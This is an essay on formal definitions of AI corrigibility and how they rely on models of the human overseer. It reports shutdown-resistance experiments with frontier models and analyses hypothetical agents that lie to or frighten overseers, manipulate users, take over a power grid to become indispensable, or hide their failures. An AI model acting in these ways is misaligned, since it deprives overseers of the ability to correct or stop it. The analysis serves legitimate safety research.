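# How formal measures of corrigibility depend on a model of the human overseer

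## Why a measure of corrigibility needs a prediction of the human

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from its overseer, the person or people entitled to correct it, including an order to shut down, and does not manipulate them to prevent that order. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion with four informal criteria. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least to report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

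These criteria conflict with the default incentives of an agent that maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under almost any utility function, the agent scores higher by continuing than by stopping. Even if it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, switching still scores poorly under its current one. Soares and colleagues reject the obvious fix, a penalty for deception, because the agent would still have an incentive to influence the programmers and would gain by searching for forms of influence that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They wanted a utility function under which this incentive never arises, so corrigibility had to be part of the quantity the agent maximises.

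Researchers also needed a way to compare proposals. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) still listed a formal definition among the things the field lacked, along with a general framework, a rigorous account of why corrigibility matters and an algorithm that achieves it. A formal definition lets researchers prove which designs satisfy it and under what assumptions. An algorithm needs a number to maximise or a constraint to check.

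Counting how often existing systems obey shutdown orders doesn't supply that number. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger their own shutdown. The three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that the evidence for dangerous shutdown resistance is thin. The rate depends so heavily on the wording of the instructions that it describes a model in only one situation, whereas the four criteria also cover what the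 system would do in situations that nobody has staged.

### The three-step shutdown problem

The formal work starts from a small problem in which the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then shuts down or carries on. Soares and colleagues say a utility function for this problem should reward shutdown once someone has pressed the shutdown button, and give the agent no reason to prevent or cause the press. It should reward building further agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, it should reward the agent for doing its task.

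To choose its first action, the agent needs to estimate how likely the programmers are to press the shutdown button after each available action. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent behaves normally, the programmers press the button with probability 0.4, so normal behaviour is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A reassuring lie reduces the value of finishing the task to 9 but also reduces the probability of a press to 0.1. Lying is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent lies.

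Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 only reverses the incentive. Normal behaviour then has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. An action that frightens the programmers into pressing the button with probability 0.9, but reduces the reward to 9 if they don't press it, has an expected reward of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent frightens them. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the shutdown reward is exactly 10, normal behaviour has a reward of 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent gains nothing from either trick.

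The 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9 in this example are all predictions about people. The 2015 model gives the agent these probabilities without specifying where they come from or what happens if they are wrong.

### A chatbot and its user

Carey and Everitt model the human in an example about a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. The overseer is the user, who is equally likely to value the conversation (l = 1) or to want it to end (l = 0). The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user (m = 1) or not (m = 0). The user then makes a request h, where 0 means "shut down" and 1 means "continue". Without manipulation, users ask for what they want, so h = l, and manipulation flips the request. The chatbot then shuts down (s = 0) or continues (s = 1). The user's utility is s(2l − 1), which is 1 if a welcome conversation continues, −1 if an unwelcome one does, and 0 after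 a shutdown.

A policy is a rule for what an agent or a person does in each situation. One policy open to the chatbot is to respect and obey, which means it doesn't manipulate the user and then does as the user asks. Half the time, the user wants to talk and gets a utility of 1. The other half, the user asks for shutdown and gets 0. The expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

A second policy is to manipulate and invert: the chatbot gets the user to make the opposite request, then does the opposite of that request. The two reversals cancel, so the conversation continues exactly when the user values it, and expected utility is again ½. The other two combinations reverse the user's wishes only once, so they end the conversations the user values and continue the others, for an expected utility of −½.

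So expected utility is the same for a chatbot that respects and obeys its user as for one that manipulates and disobeys. We can distinguish them with an intervention, which means fixing one variable in the model by hand and letting everything else run as before. If we fix the request at "shut down", the respect-and-obey chatbot always stops and the manipulate-and-invert chatbot never does. This test doesn't require a prediction of what the user will ask for, because the intervention sets the request.

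Manipulation is harder to test for because the test requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one fact of a particular case had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Suppose a user wants to stop, but the chatbot manipulates them into asking it to continue. Without the manipulation, the user would have asked it to shut down. A log can't contain this counterfactual response, because it records only the conversation in which the user was manipulated. Working out the response requires a rule for how the user reacts both with and without manipulation. Such a rule is a human model, which the agent or its designers use to predict how the overseer will act.

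The human model in the example consists of a single assumption, that manipulation flips the user's request. If real users are instead immune to this chatbot's manipulation, they ask for what they want in every case, and the expected utilities change as follows.

| Policy | Manipulation flips the request | User is immune to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | ½ | ½ |
| Manipulate and invert | ½ | −½ |
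| Respect and invert | −½ | −½ |
| Manipulate and obey | −½ | ½ |

Respect-and-obey still gets ½ because it does not depend on how manipulation works, whereas manipulate-and-invert depends on that entirely. Yet an agent that believes the first column is correct and cares only about expected utility has no reason to prefer either.

### A human who makes mistakes

Users who always ask for what they want are a convenience of the example. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the usual replacement, the Boltzmann-rational human, as the standard model of human decision-making. This modelled person picks better options more often than worse ones, and does so more reliably as the gap in value grows. With two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

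P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B))).

The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the better one. (Some papers turn the scale round. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, zero stands for the perfectly rational human.)

For the chatbot's user, the right request is worth 1 more than the wrong one. The user makes the right request with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, at β = 1 and with probability 0.88 at β = 2. Under respect-and-obey, a mistake lowers utility by 1, whether it ends a welcome conversation or prolongs an unwelcome one. If p is the probability of a correct request, expected utility is ½p − ½(1 − p), or p − ½, which is 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 2. The chatbot behaves identically in both cases, but its score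 is about two thirds higher in the second because β, which describes the user, is higher.

A number like this can also determine whether an agent submits to oversight at all. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. It aims to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that is. If the human is perfectly rational, letting her decide is never worse than the other options, because she blocks the plan only when it is bad for her. If she makes mistakes, a robot that is already fairly sure of its plan can expect to do better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. A robot whose human model underrates a competent adult will bypass the adult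 for the same reason.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled justification for the Boltzmann formula as the maximum-entropy distribution for a person who achieves a given average reward, meaning that it assumes nothing else about how the person chooses. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to other plausible models of noisy choice, such as maximising over randomly perturbed utilities, and argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models than the Boltzmann formula.

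The value of β is also hard to determine. Only the product of β and the utility difference appears in the formula, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can make the same choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that choices therefore cannot identify β without a separate reward function to calibrate against. The common form of the model just sets β to 1.

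People's mistakes are also systematic, which is probably a worse problem. Horter and colleagues cite the Linda problem, in which people read a description of a politically active woman and most then judge "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible. A Boltzmann-rational human with any β above zero chooses the better of two options more than half the time, so no setting of β can reproduce a person whom a bias makes usually wrong. The manipulated user in the chatbot example, who reliably asks for the opposite of what they want, is such a person. This gap in the standard model matters because manipulation is what a measure of corrigibility most needs to detect.

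### Definition, modelled objective and estimate

"A measure of corrigibility" can mean a definition, an objective computed from a model of the human, or an estimate of that objective, and each can fail in a different way.

Whether a definition holds depends on the actual agent and human, not on anyone's beliefs about the human. Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero. Their formal variant of corrigibility, shutdown instructability, requires obedience and other conditions, including vigilance, which concerns whether the human requests shutdown when it is needed. They describe shutdown instructability as "explicitly a joint property of the agent and human", so the same chatbot may satisfy the definition with one user but not with another.

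Because an agent lacks complete access to a person, it can only optimise a modelled objective, a number computed with the human model in the person's place. For example, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI system should promote people's long-term power to attain their goals, and they expect corrigibility to follow. For each goal a person might have, the system computes the chance that the person attains it, with a discount for delay, and then combines the results across goals, people and time. The system needs no beliefs about which goals people actually hold, but it does need what the paper calls "some given model of human behavior", a rule for how a person with any given goal would act in each state of the world. Model error, the gap between what the human model predicts and what the person does, enters the objective through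 this rule.

In a system of realistic size, nobody can add up every possible course of events, so designers would have to estimate the objective by averaging over many rollouts. A rollout is one simulated run of the agent, the human model and the environment. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the value that infinitely many rollouts would give.

The chatbot example shows the difference between sampling error and model error. Suppose the chatbot's designers simulate users with β = 2 when real users have β = 1. For respect-and-obey, the modelled objective is 0.38 and the true expected utility is 0.23. The estimate typically lands within about 0.06 of 0.38 with 100 rollouts, and within about 0.006 with 10,000. The remaining gap of 0.15 is model error, which more rollouts cannot reduce. It does little harm here because the policy is beneficial on either figure. It matters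 more for manipulate-and-invert, because if manipulation flips the simulated users but real users are immune, the average over rollouts converges to ½ while the true expected utility is −½.

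## Shutdown instructability, term by term

Shutdown instructability puts three conditions on an agent's policy: the agent obeys shutdown requests, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. Carey and Everitt write each condition as a formula about the three-step shutdown problem. The human's request H comes between the agent's first and second decisions, S = 0 means that the agent has shut down, and U is the human's utility. If the agent runs for a long time, the same formulas apply at each moment, and everything it has done so far counts as the first decision. The definition doesn't restrict how the human chooses H, so it covers people who are biased or inattentive as well as Boltzmann-rational ones.

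### Obedience

An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" marks an intervention, so the agent must shut down with certainty when we set the request to "shut down". S also covers any agents this one has built, so an agent that stops its own process but leaves copies running is disobedient.

As in the chatbot example, this test doesn't require predicting what the human will ask for. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, under which the agent never ignores a request that the human actually makes. This version does depend on what the human asks for. A chatbot that charms every user into staying is weakly obedient even if it would ignore a request, because no user ever makes one.

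Testers can also impose requests in practice. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in recorded runs, taken from existing benchmarks and developers' sessions with AI systems, and evaluates how models respond. The tester chooses when the request arrives, so the result doesn't depend on guessing when a real developer would send one. But the test covers only the recorded situations, whereas the formula covers every situation that can arise under the agent's policy.

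Obedience does require a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that unplugging the system could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other agents. Ideally, they say, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. This is hard to specify, but the difficulty doesn't come from predicting the overseer.

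### Vigilance

An obedient agent is still dangerous if the human never tells it to stop. Let i be the information that the human has when making the request, and let U_stop be the utility the human would get if the agent shut down at that point, whatever the request. The human is vigilant if

E[U | i] < E[U_stop | i] implies H = 0.

The left-hand side is the human's average utility given that information and what the agent actually goes on to do. So the human must request shutdown whenever their information implies that they would otherwise do worse on average than if the agent stopped. Let C be 0 when the human is vigilant and 1 when they are not. The agent's policy ensures vigilance if P(C = 0) = 1.

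Carey and Everitt describe a vigilant human in prose as one who requests shutdown whenever the expected utility of letting the agent proceed is negative, and *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) restates the condition the same way. That matches the formula if shutting down is worth zero, but not in general. If continuing is worth 1 and stopping is worth 2, the formula requires the human to request shutdown, but the prose version doesn't.

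To check the formula for a policy, we need to know what information the human has, how they respond to it, and how much utility they get if the agent continues and if it stops. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the result depends heavily on how the user responds. The table gives the probability that the user is vigilant under each of the chatbot's four policies. All four are cautious, because a shutdown always gives the user a utility of 0.

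| Policy | Obedient? | Vigilance if manipulation flips the request | Vigilance if users are immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulate and obey | Yes | ½ | 1 |
| Respect and invert | No | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | No | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, a manipulated user who wants to leave asks the chatbot to continue, and it does. Half of users want to leave, so vigilance fails half the time. If users are immune to manipulation, the same chatbot satisfies all three conditions.

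The last row is more surprising, because the chatbot manipulates its users and yet they all count as vigilant. When a user who wants to leave asks it to continue, it stops instead, so the user loses nothing by failing to request shutdown. This policy fails only on obedience. Vigilance therefore depends only on whether users ask for shutdown when they need to, not on what they would have said without the manipulation.

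The formula also uses the agent's actual policy rather than the human's beliefs about it. Suppose an agent's work turns out well 90% of the time, which is worth 1 to the human, and badly 10% of the time, which is worth −4. Stopping is worth 0. The agent knows whether its work will turn out well but tells the human nothing. Given what the human observes, the expected value of continuing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so a vigilant human can let the agent continue. If the work went badly 30% of the time, the expected value would be −0.5, and a vigilant human would have to request shutdown. The human observes the same thing at either failure rate, so to be vigilant without requesting shutdown every time, they would need to know how often the agent fails.

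A human can be vigilant simply by requesting shutdown every time. Carey and Everitt allow this, and note that more information about the agent's future policy helps a human stay vigilant with fewer requests.

### Caution

An agent is cautious if

E[U_stop] ≥ 0,

where zero is whatever level of utility counts as neutral for the human. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Imagine that an agent takes over a town's power grid and dismantles the old controls. It runs the grid badly, which is worth −1 to the town, but shutting it down would cause a long blackout, worth −3. A vigilant overseer has no reason to request shutdown, since −1 is better than −3. The agent would obey if asked. So obedience and vigilance both hold, and the town is still worse off than the neutral level. Caution rules this policy out because −3 is below zero.

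As with obedience, we impose the shutdown, so we don't need to predict the request. We still need the human's utility after the shutdown, which can depend on what people do. If the town's engineers have kept a manual backup and know how to use it, there is no blackout, and the same takeover may count as cautious.

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that the human can always shut down without disutility, but their formula averages over situations. If shutting down is worth 1 in nine situations out of ten and −5 in the tenth, the average is 0.4 and the agent counts as cautious. In the tenth situation, shutting it down still causes disutility, so a vigilant human would leave it running for any outcome better than −5.

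### Why the three conditions guarantee benefit

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof sorts the information the human might have into two groups. Group A contains every i that can occur and for which E[U | i] < E[U_stop | i], so these are the cases in which a vigilant human requests shutdown. Group B contains the rest. Expected utility is the sum over both groups:

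E[U] = Σ_A P(i) E[U | i] + Σ_B P(i) E[U | i].

In group B, the human does at least as well as they would if the agent stopped. Replacing U with U_stop there can only lower the total or leave it unchanged:

E[U] ≥ Σ_A P(i) E[U | i] + Σ_B P(i) E[U_stop | i].

The next step is the one that uses vigilance with probability one. In group A, the human is certain to request shutdown, and by obedience the agent is certain to comply. The human therefore gets U_stop, and we can make the same replacement in group A without changing anything:

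E[U] ≥ Σ_A P(i) E[U_stop | i] + Σ_B P(i) E[U_stop | i] = E[U_stop].

The final equality holds because the human's information and request come before the agent's second decision, so a shutdown imposed at that point can't change them. By caution, E[U_stop] ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

If the human might fail to make a request anywhere in group A, the replacement fails there, and the three conditions don't limit how bad continuing could be. The proof needs only the weak version of obedience, in which the agent complies with requests the human actually makes. The full version matters if the human's goals might change. Together with vigilance, it is equivalent to a property called non-obstruction, provided the change in goals leaves vigilance intact.

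The result itself is modest. An agent that always shuts down harmlessly is beneficial in this sense, and also useless.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which neither player sees everything. Nayebi's agent gives top priority to waiting for the human's approval, followed by keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. It waits for approval even if the human makes mistakes. But Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can satisfy the corrigibility criteria while leaving the human with negative expected utility. To show that the proposed agent does benefit the human, Nayebi assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless, and then applies Carey and Everitt's result. The proof of benefit therefore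 still depends on vigilance, but as an assumption about the overseer instead of something the agent has to ensure.

### An algorithm that needs the human model

Carey and Everitt turn the definition into an algorithm, which they call constrained optimisation. The designers choose a utility function R for the agent's task, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest E[R] among those that satisfy

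- P(C = 0) = 1,
- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, and
- E[U_stop] ≥ 0.

If any policy satisfies all three constraints, the algorithm's output is shutdown instructable. This follows at once from the definition.

The inputs are difficult to obtain because they include the distribution of C under every policy. Designers can watch how people respond to a policy that is already running, but an optimiser also has to compare policies that nobody has run. An agent that chooses between two actions in each of ten situations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and nobody is going to test the operator under all of them, even though an operator who is alert under one may stop paying attention under another. The probabilities therefore have to come from a human model, which becomes part of the objective because it determines which policies the optimiser may choose from. In the chatbot example, respect-and-obey is the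 only one of the four policies that passes under a model in which manipulation flips requests, but manipulate-and-obey also passes if users are modelled as immune.

The usual human model makes the vigilance constraint very hard to satisfy. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 who wants to leave will fail to say so with probability 0.27. Respect-and-obey then has a vigilance probability of 1 − ½ × 0.27, or about 0.87. A larger β raises this probability, but no finite β brings it to one. Only chatbots that end every conversation satisfy the constraints, because the user's mistakes then make no difference. Designers who wanted a usable chatbot would have to accept a threshold below one, which the benefit proof wouldn't cover.

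Designers also can't read the answer off a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which. Carey (2024) lists this limitation in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*: diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't measure its strength, while obedience, vigilance and caution depend on precisely how one variable responds to another.

### Is the algorithm circular?

Carey and Everitt raise the most obvious objection themselves. The definitions of vigilance and caution both contain the human's true utility function, U, so anyone applying the algorithm directly would need U as well as an accurate model of the environment. But designers who had U could build an agent that simply maximises it, and that agent would have little need of instructions. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to make a system accept correction even if its utility function was wrong, and an algorithm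 that takes the correct utility function as an input doesn't achieve that. Nayebi similarly objects that relying on an explicit human utility baseline limits practical use.

Carey and Everitt reply that designers may be able to approximate vigilance and caution without fully knowing U. To promote vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, or designers could train the agent to spell out the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods might remove the incentive to lie, and interpretability tools might detect lies. To promote caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. The formal definition is the target for these methods, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing ones to fall short because probability one is a strict requirement.

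I think the reply answers the charge of circularity, because checking vigilance doesn't require knowing all of U. It only requires knowing whether stopping is better than continuing in each situation, and an overseer can often judge that without assigning a number to either.

But none of these methods yields the distribution of C under every policy. A debate may make an overseer more vigilant, but measuring the resulting vigilance still requires either a model of the human or tests on people. Carey acknowledged in 2024 that the field still needed a theory of how to assure vigilance, particularly of how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information the overseer needs.

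### What the definition permits

A shutdown instructable agent may still manipulate people. It can influence their moods, their preferences or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

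The definition even allows the agent to manipulate the human into being vigilant. Vigilant people can request shutdown more often than they need to, so an agent could frighten its overseers into stopping it and still satisfy the definition, provided that its good effects offset the harm of the fright. Soares and colleagues would exclude this by requiring that the agent have no reason to cause a shutdown request. Thorstad deliberately drops that requirement, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

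The formulas for shutdown instructability let an agent hide a good deal, because they guarantee only that the human does no worse than under shutdown. This makes them weaker than Carey and Everitt's claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or the withholding of information to avoid shutdown. The agent that kept quiet about its failures, which occurred 10% of the time, satisfies all three conditions if it obeys requests. If it had reported them, the human would have stopped it in those cases and received 0.9 on average instead of 0.5.

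These gaps come partly from a deliberate choice. Soares and colleagues wrote about what an agent attempts to do, whereas shutdown instructability concerns only the agent's behaviour and its consequences. That makes the definition easier to test, because testers don't need access to the agent's internals or a theory of its intentions. The definition is also stricter than some alternatives. Gunter and colleagues measure whether an agent eventually reaches a safe state such as shutdown, and their model doesn't include a human request. They call shutdown instructability stronger and more nuanced because their own measure allows an agent to resist for a while, or to influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it stops later.

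A certificate of shutdown instructability covers only one human and one interaction. If the day-shift operator catches every fault but a tired colleague on the night shift misses some, the same agent may satisfy the definition only during the day shift. Even then, the certificate remains valid only while the day-shift operator keeps supervising the agent.

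## Measures of the options a human keeps

The formulas for shutdown instructability contain a single utility function, the one the human has. But people change their minds, and designers rarely know exactly what an overseer wants. Another family of measures quantifies how well a person could pursue each of many possible goals while the agent is running. Designers who use such a measure don't need to identify the person's utility function, but they do need to predict how the person would act on every goal in the set, including goals the person doesn't have.

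### Non-obstruction

The simplest of these measures is non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on doesn't leave the human worse off under any of them. Carey and Everitt trace the idea to Alex Turner, who suggested in 2020 that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems.

A goal P is a payoff function, which assigns a number to each way that things can end. The human policy function, pol, takes a goal and returns the way the person would act on it, so pol("paint the walls blue") is the person's plan for painting the walls blue. Let V_P(on) be the payoff the person can expect from following pol(P) with the agent switched on, and V_P(off) the payoff they can expect with it off. The agent is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

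V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S.

In a hypothetical game, a person decides whether to switch on an agent. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the agent chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the person has no further say. People get a payoff of 1 for their favourite outcome and 0 for any other.

| Person's favourite | Agent off | Agent picks pancakes | Agent picks donuts | Agent picks dogs |
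|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donuts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the agent picks, it obstructs at least one goal, because it has only one policy and that policy can't depend on a goal it doesn't know. If the agent instead asks the person what they want and then provides it, every person who asks for their favourite gets 1. The agent then obstructs nobody, without working out anyone's goal in advance.

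The result depends on people asking for what they want. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks their favourite from two options with probability 0.73, but from three with probability 0.58. The extra option gives a donut lover another way to choose wrongly, so switching on the agent that asks makes them worse off. With β = 5, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.987, and the agent would pass if the inequality allowed a small tolerance.

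Non-obstruction deals with manipulation without having to define it. If someone asks an agent for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones no matter what they originally liked, the agent has obstructed every goal that other shoes would have served better. To detect this, we'd need to know what the same person would have bought with different tastes.

Neither corrigibility nor non-obstruction implies the other. An agent that never resists correction may still act too fast for anyone to correct it, and so obstruct people. Conversely, an agent that hides, compensates for the electricity it used and later destroys itself may obstruct nobody, although nobody could have corrected it.

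The definition describes what would actually happen if someone switched the agent on, and it doesn't require the agent to have a model of the human. Because pol stands for whatever the person really would do, the definition itself contains no model error. But nobody can work out this function for a real person. With 100 goals in the set, the inequality involves 200 expected payoffs. The person has one goal and either switches the agent on or doesn't, so at least 199 of the 200 are counterfactual.

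The "off" side of the inequality also depends on more than the overseer. If people would otherwise switch on some other system that ruins everything, an agent that ruins everything first counts as non-obstructive. The same problem can arise slowly when companies deploy one system after another to maximise clicks on adverts, and each takes away a little of people's control over their lives. Eventually the baseline is so low that an agent that barely helps can pass. Comparing every agent with a fixed period, such as the early twenty-first century, would avoid this, but it would require predicting how people would have pursued their goals in a world that no longer exists.

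### How good a decision-maker should pol be?

Critics of non-obstruction have pointed to a dilemma about human mistakes.

Suppose first that pol describes someone who pursues every goal well. An agent hands its operator a control panel. The right settings lead to an outcome worth 10, the wrong ones lead to an outcome worth −1,000, and leaving the agent off is worth 5. The modelled operator always finds the right settings, so the agent passes, since 10 is more than 5. A real operator who finds them 95% of the time has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. The criterion does not protect this operator, because it guarantees good results only for people who perform as well as the modelled operator.

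Now suppose pol includes people's real mistakes. Someone can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, so they would act the same way in either case. Their current plan achieves 100% of the possible value for Q but only 40% for P. The agent knows another plan that would achieve 99% for Q and 90% for P. If the person is equally likely to turn out to want either, the new plan raises their average from 70% to 94.5%. But telling them about it would lower the value for Q from 100% to 99%, so non-obstruction forbids telling them.

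The agent may even have to prevent the person from finding out. With the agent off, the person would have rushed ahead with the plan for Q. If switching it on gives them time to reconsider, they do worse at achieving Q than they would have with it off, and the agent can satisfy the criterion by making the original plan irreversible before they change their mind.

A tolerance helps in this example. If the agent only has to preserve 98% of the value for each goal, it is allowed to reveal the new plan. It still couldn't reveal a plan that lowered the value for Q by 5%, however much the plan raised the value for P. Another fix is to compare the agent with a baseline in which the human already knows everything the agent knows, so that hiding information no longer helps it pass. But an agent that assumes people know things they don't can again put them in situations that only better-informed people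 could handle.

The dilemma does not undermine Turner's position, because he offered non-obstruction as an explanation of what corrigibility is good for, not as a rule for choosing an agent's actions. The explanation depends only on the pol that people actually have. A bad pol is not a special problem for non-obstruction either, since someone who pursues their goals badly can also get bad results from a perfectly correctable agent.

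This is a good defence of the explanation, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to optimise non-obstruction or certify that an agent satisfies it. They have to write down some version of pol, and the dilemma applies to that version.

### The equivalence theorem

Carey and Everitt adapted non-obstruction to the three-step shutdown problem, and in doing so found a way to avoid writing down pol. In their version, a change of values has two parts: a new utility function and a new rule for how the human makes the request. A user who comes to like the chatbot, for example, may stop asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, after each one, the human does at least as well on average as they would if the agent shut down:

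E[U] ≥ E[U_stop].

Carey and Everitt's baseline is an agent that stops partway through, whereas Turner's is an agent that nobody ever switched on. The two tests can therefore give different results for the agent that has taken over the town's power grid. It passes Carey and Everitt's test because the town does better with it running (−1) than after a shutdown (−3). It fails Turner's if the town was at the neutral level of 0 before the takeover, because the town is now below that level.

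Carey and Everitt restrict changes of values to those that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every case in which they were vigilant before. A case fixes every chance event in the model, including what the human privately wants. Keeping the same overall rate of vigilance isn't enough. For example, a human might be vigilant in nine cases out of ten both before and after a change, but the change doesn't preserve vigilance if they are no longer vigilant in one of the original nine.

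The theorem states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance.

One direction follows from the proof that shutdown instructability is beneficial. A human who was certain to be vigilant before the change is still certain to be vigilant after it. The agent also remains obedient, because the obedience test imposes the request regardless of how the human would now choose it. The steps of the earlier proof then give E[U] ≥ E[U_stop]. This result doesn't require caution, which was used only in the last step of that proof.

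For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take any policy that disobeys or fails to keep the human vigilant, and construct a change of values that makes the failure as bad as they like. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot illustrates this. Under the original values, it continues exactly when the user wants it to. Now suppose the user makes the same requests but cares only about being obeyed, with obedience worth 1 and disobedience worth −1.

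| User's original wish | Manipulated request | What the chatbot does | Utility | Utility if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | Continue | Shuts down | −1 | −1 |
| Keep talking | Shut down | Continues | −1 | 1 |

The user is vigilant in both rows because in the first, shutting down would be no better than what the chatbot does, and in the second, the user requests shutdown. Yet the user gets −1 on average, compared with 0 if the chatbot always shut down, so the chatbot is obstructive.

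Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it stops whenever continuing would be worse, whether or not anyone asks. Manipulate-and-invert has this property under the original values, so shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. They present this as a key advantage of instructable agents over ones that work out for themselves when to stop. Michael Dennis had suggested, in a comment on Turner's idea, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive, and the theorem partly confirms his conjecture.

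Under the theorem, designers don't need to predict exactly what the human would do for each goal. The theorem covers any new behaviour, provided that the human remains vigilant. But whether they remain vigilant depends on how they would respond if their values were different. An operator who is asleep while an agent does work they're happy with counts as vigilant, because they have no need to request shutdown. If their values changed so that the agent ought to stop, they would still be asleep, and would no longer be vigilant. The theorem guarantees nothing about such a change. Nobody can check the condition directly, because in any one case the operator has one set of values, and we would need to know how they'd respond with another.

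### From chances to bits of power

Non-obstruction must hold for each goal separately, so the agent may not reveal the better plan. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine the goals into one number that an AI system (the "robot") can try to increase. They call this number the person's power and measure it in bits.

In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want to reach. The person either reaches one of them or doesn't, so their success with each goal g is a probability, V(g), with a discount for delay. The probability depends on how the person would act if they had that goal, and on what the robot does. Power is then calculated in two steps:

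X = Σ_g V(g)^ζ, and W = log₂ X.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has X = k and so log₂ k bits of power, which is one bit for two options and two bits for four. The exponent makes unreliable options count for less. Suppose a person chooses between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. They can attain any one of four goals with probability ½, so X = 4 × ¼ = 1 and they have 0 bits of power. Power can also be negative. If one of four equally likely outcomes occurs and the person can't influence which, X = 4 × 1/16 = ¼, which gives −2 bits.

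The human model affects every term of the sum. In the example of the person who chooses between donuts and dogs while the agent is off, suppose those are the only two goals.

| β | Chance of getting the favourite | X | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.55 | 0.63 |
| No mistakes | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The person has the same two options in every row. Doubling β from 1 to 2 multiplies their measured power by more than six. When X is close to 1, the logarithm is close to zero, so even a modest error in β can cause a large proportional error in measured power.

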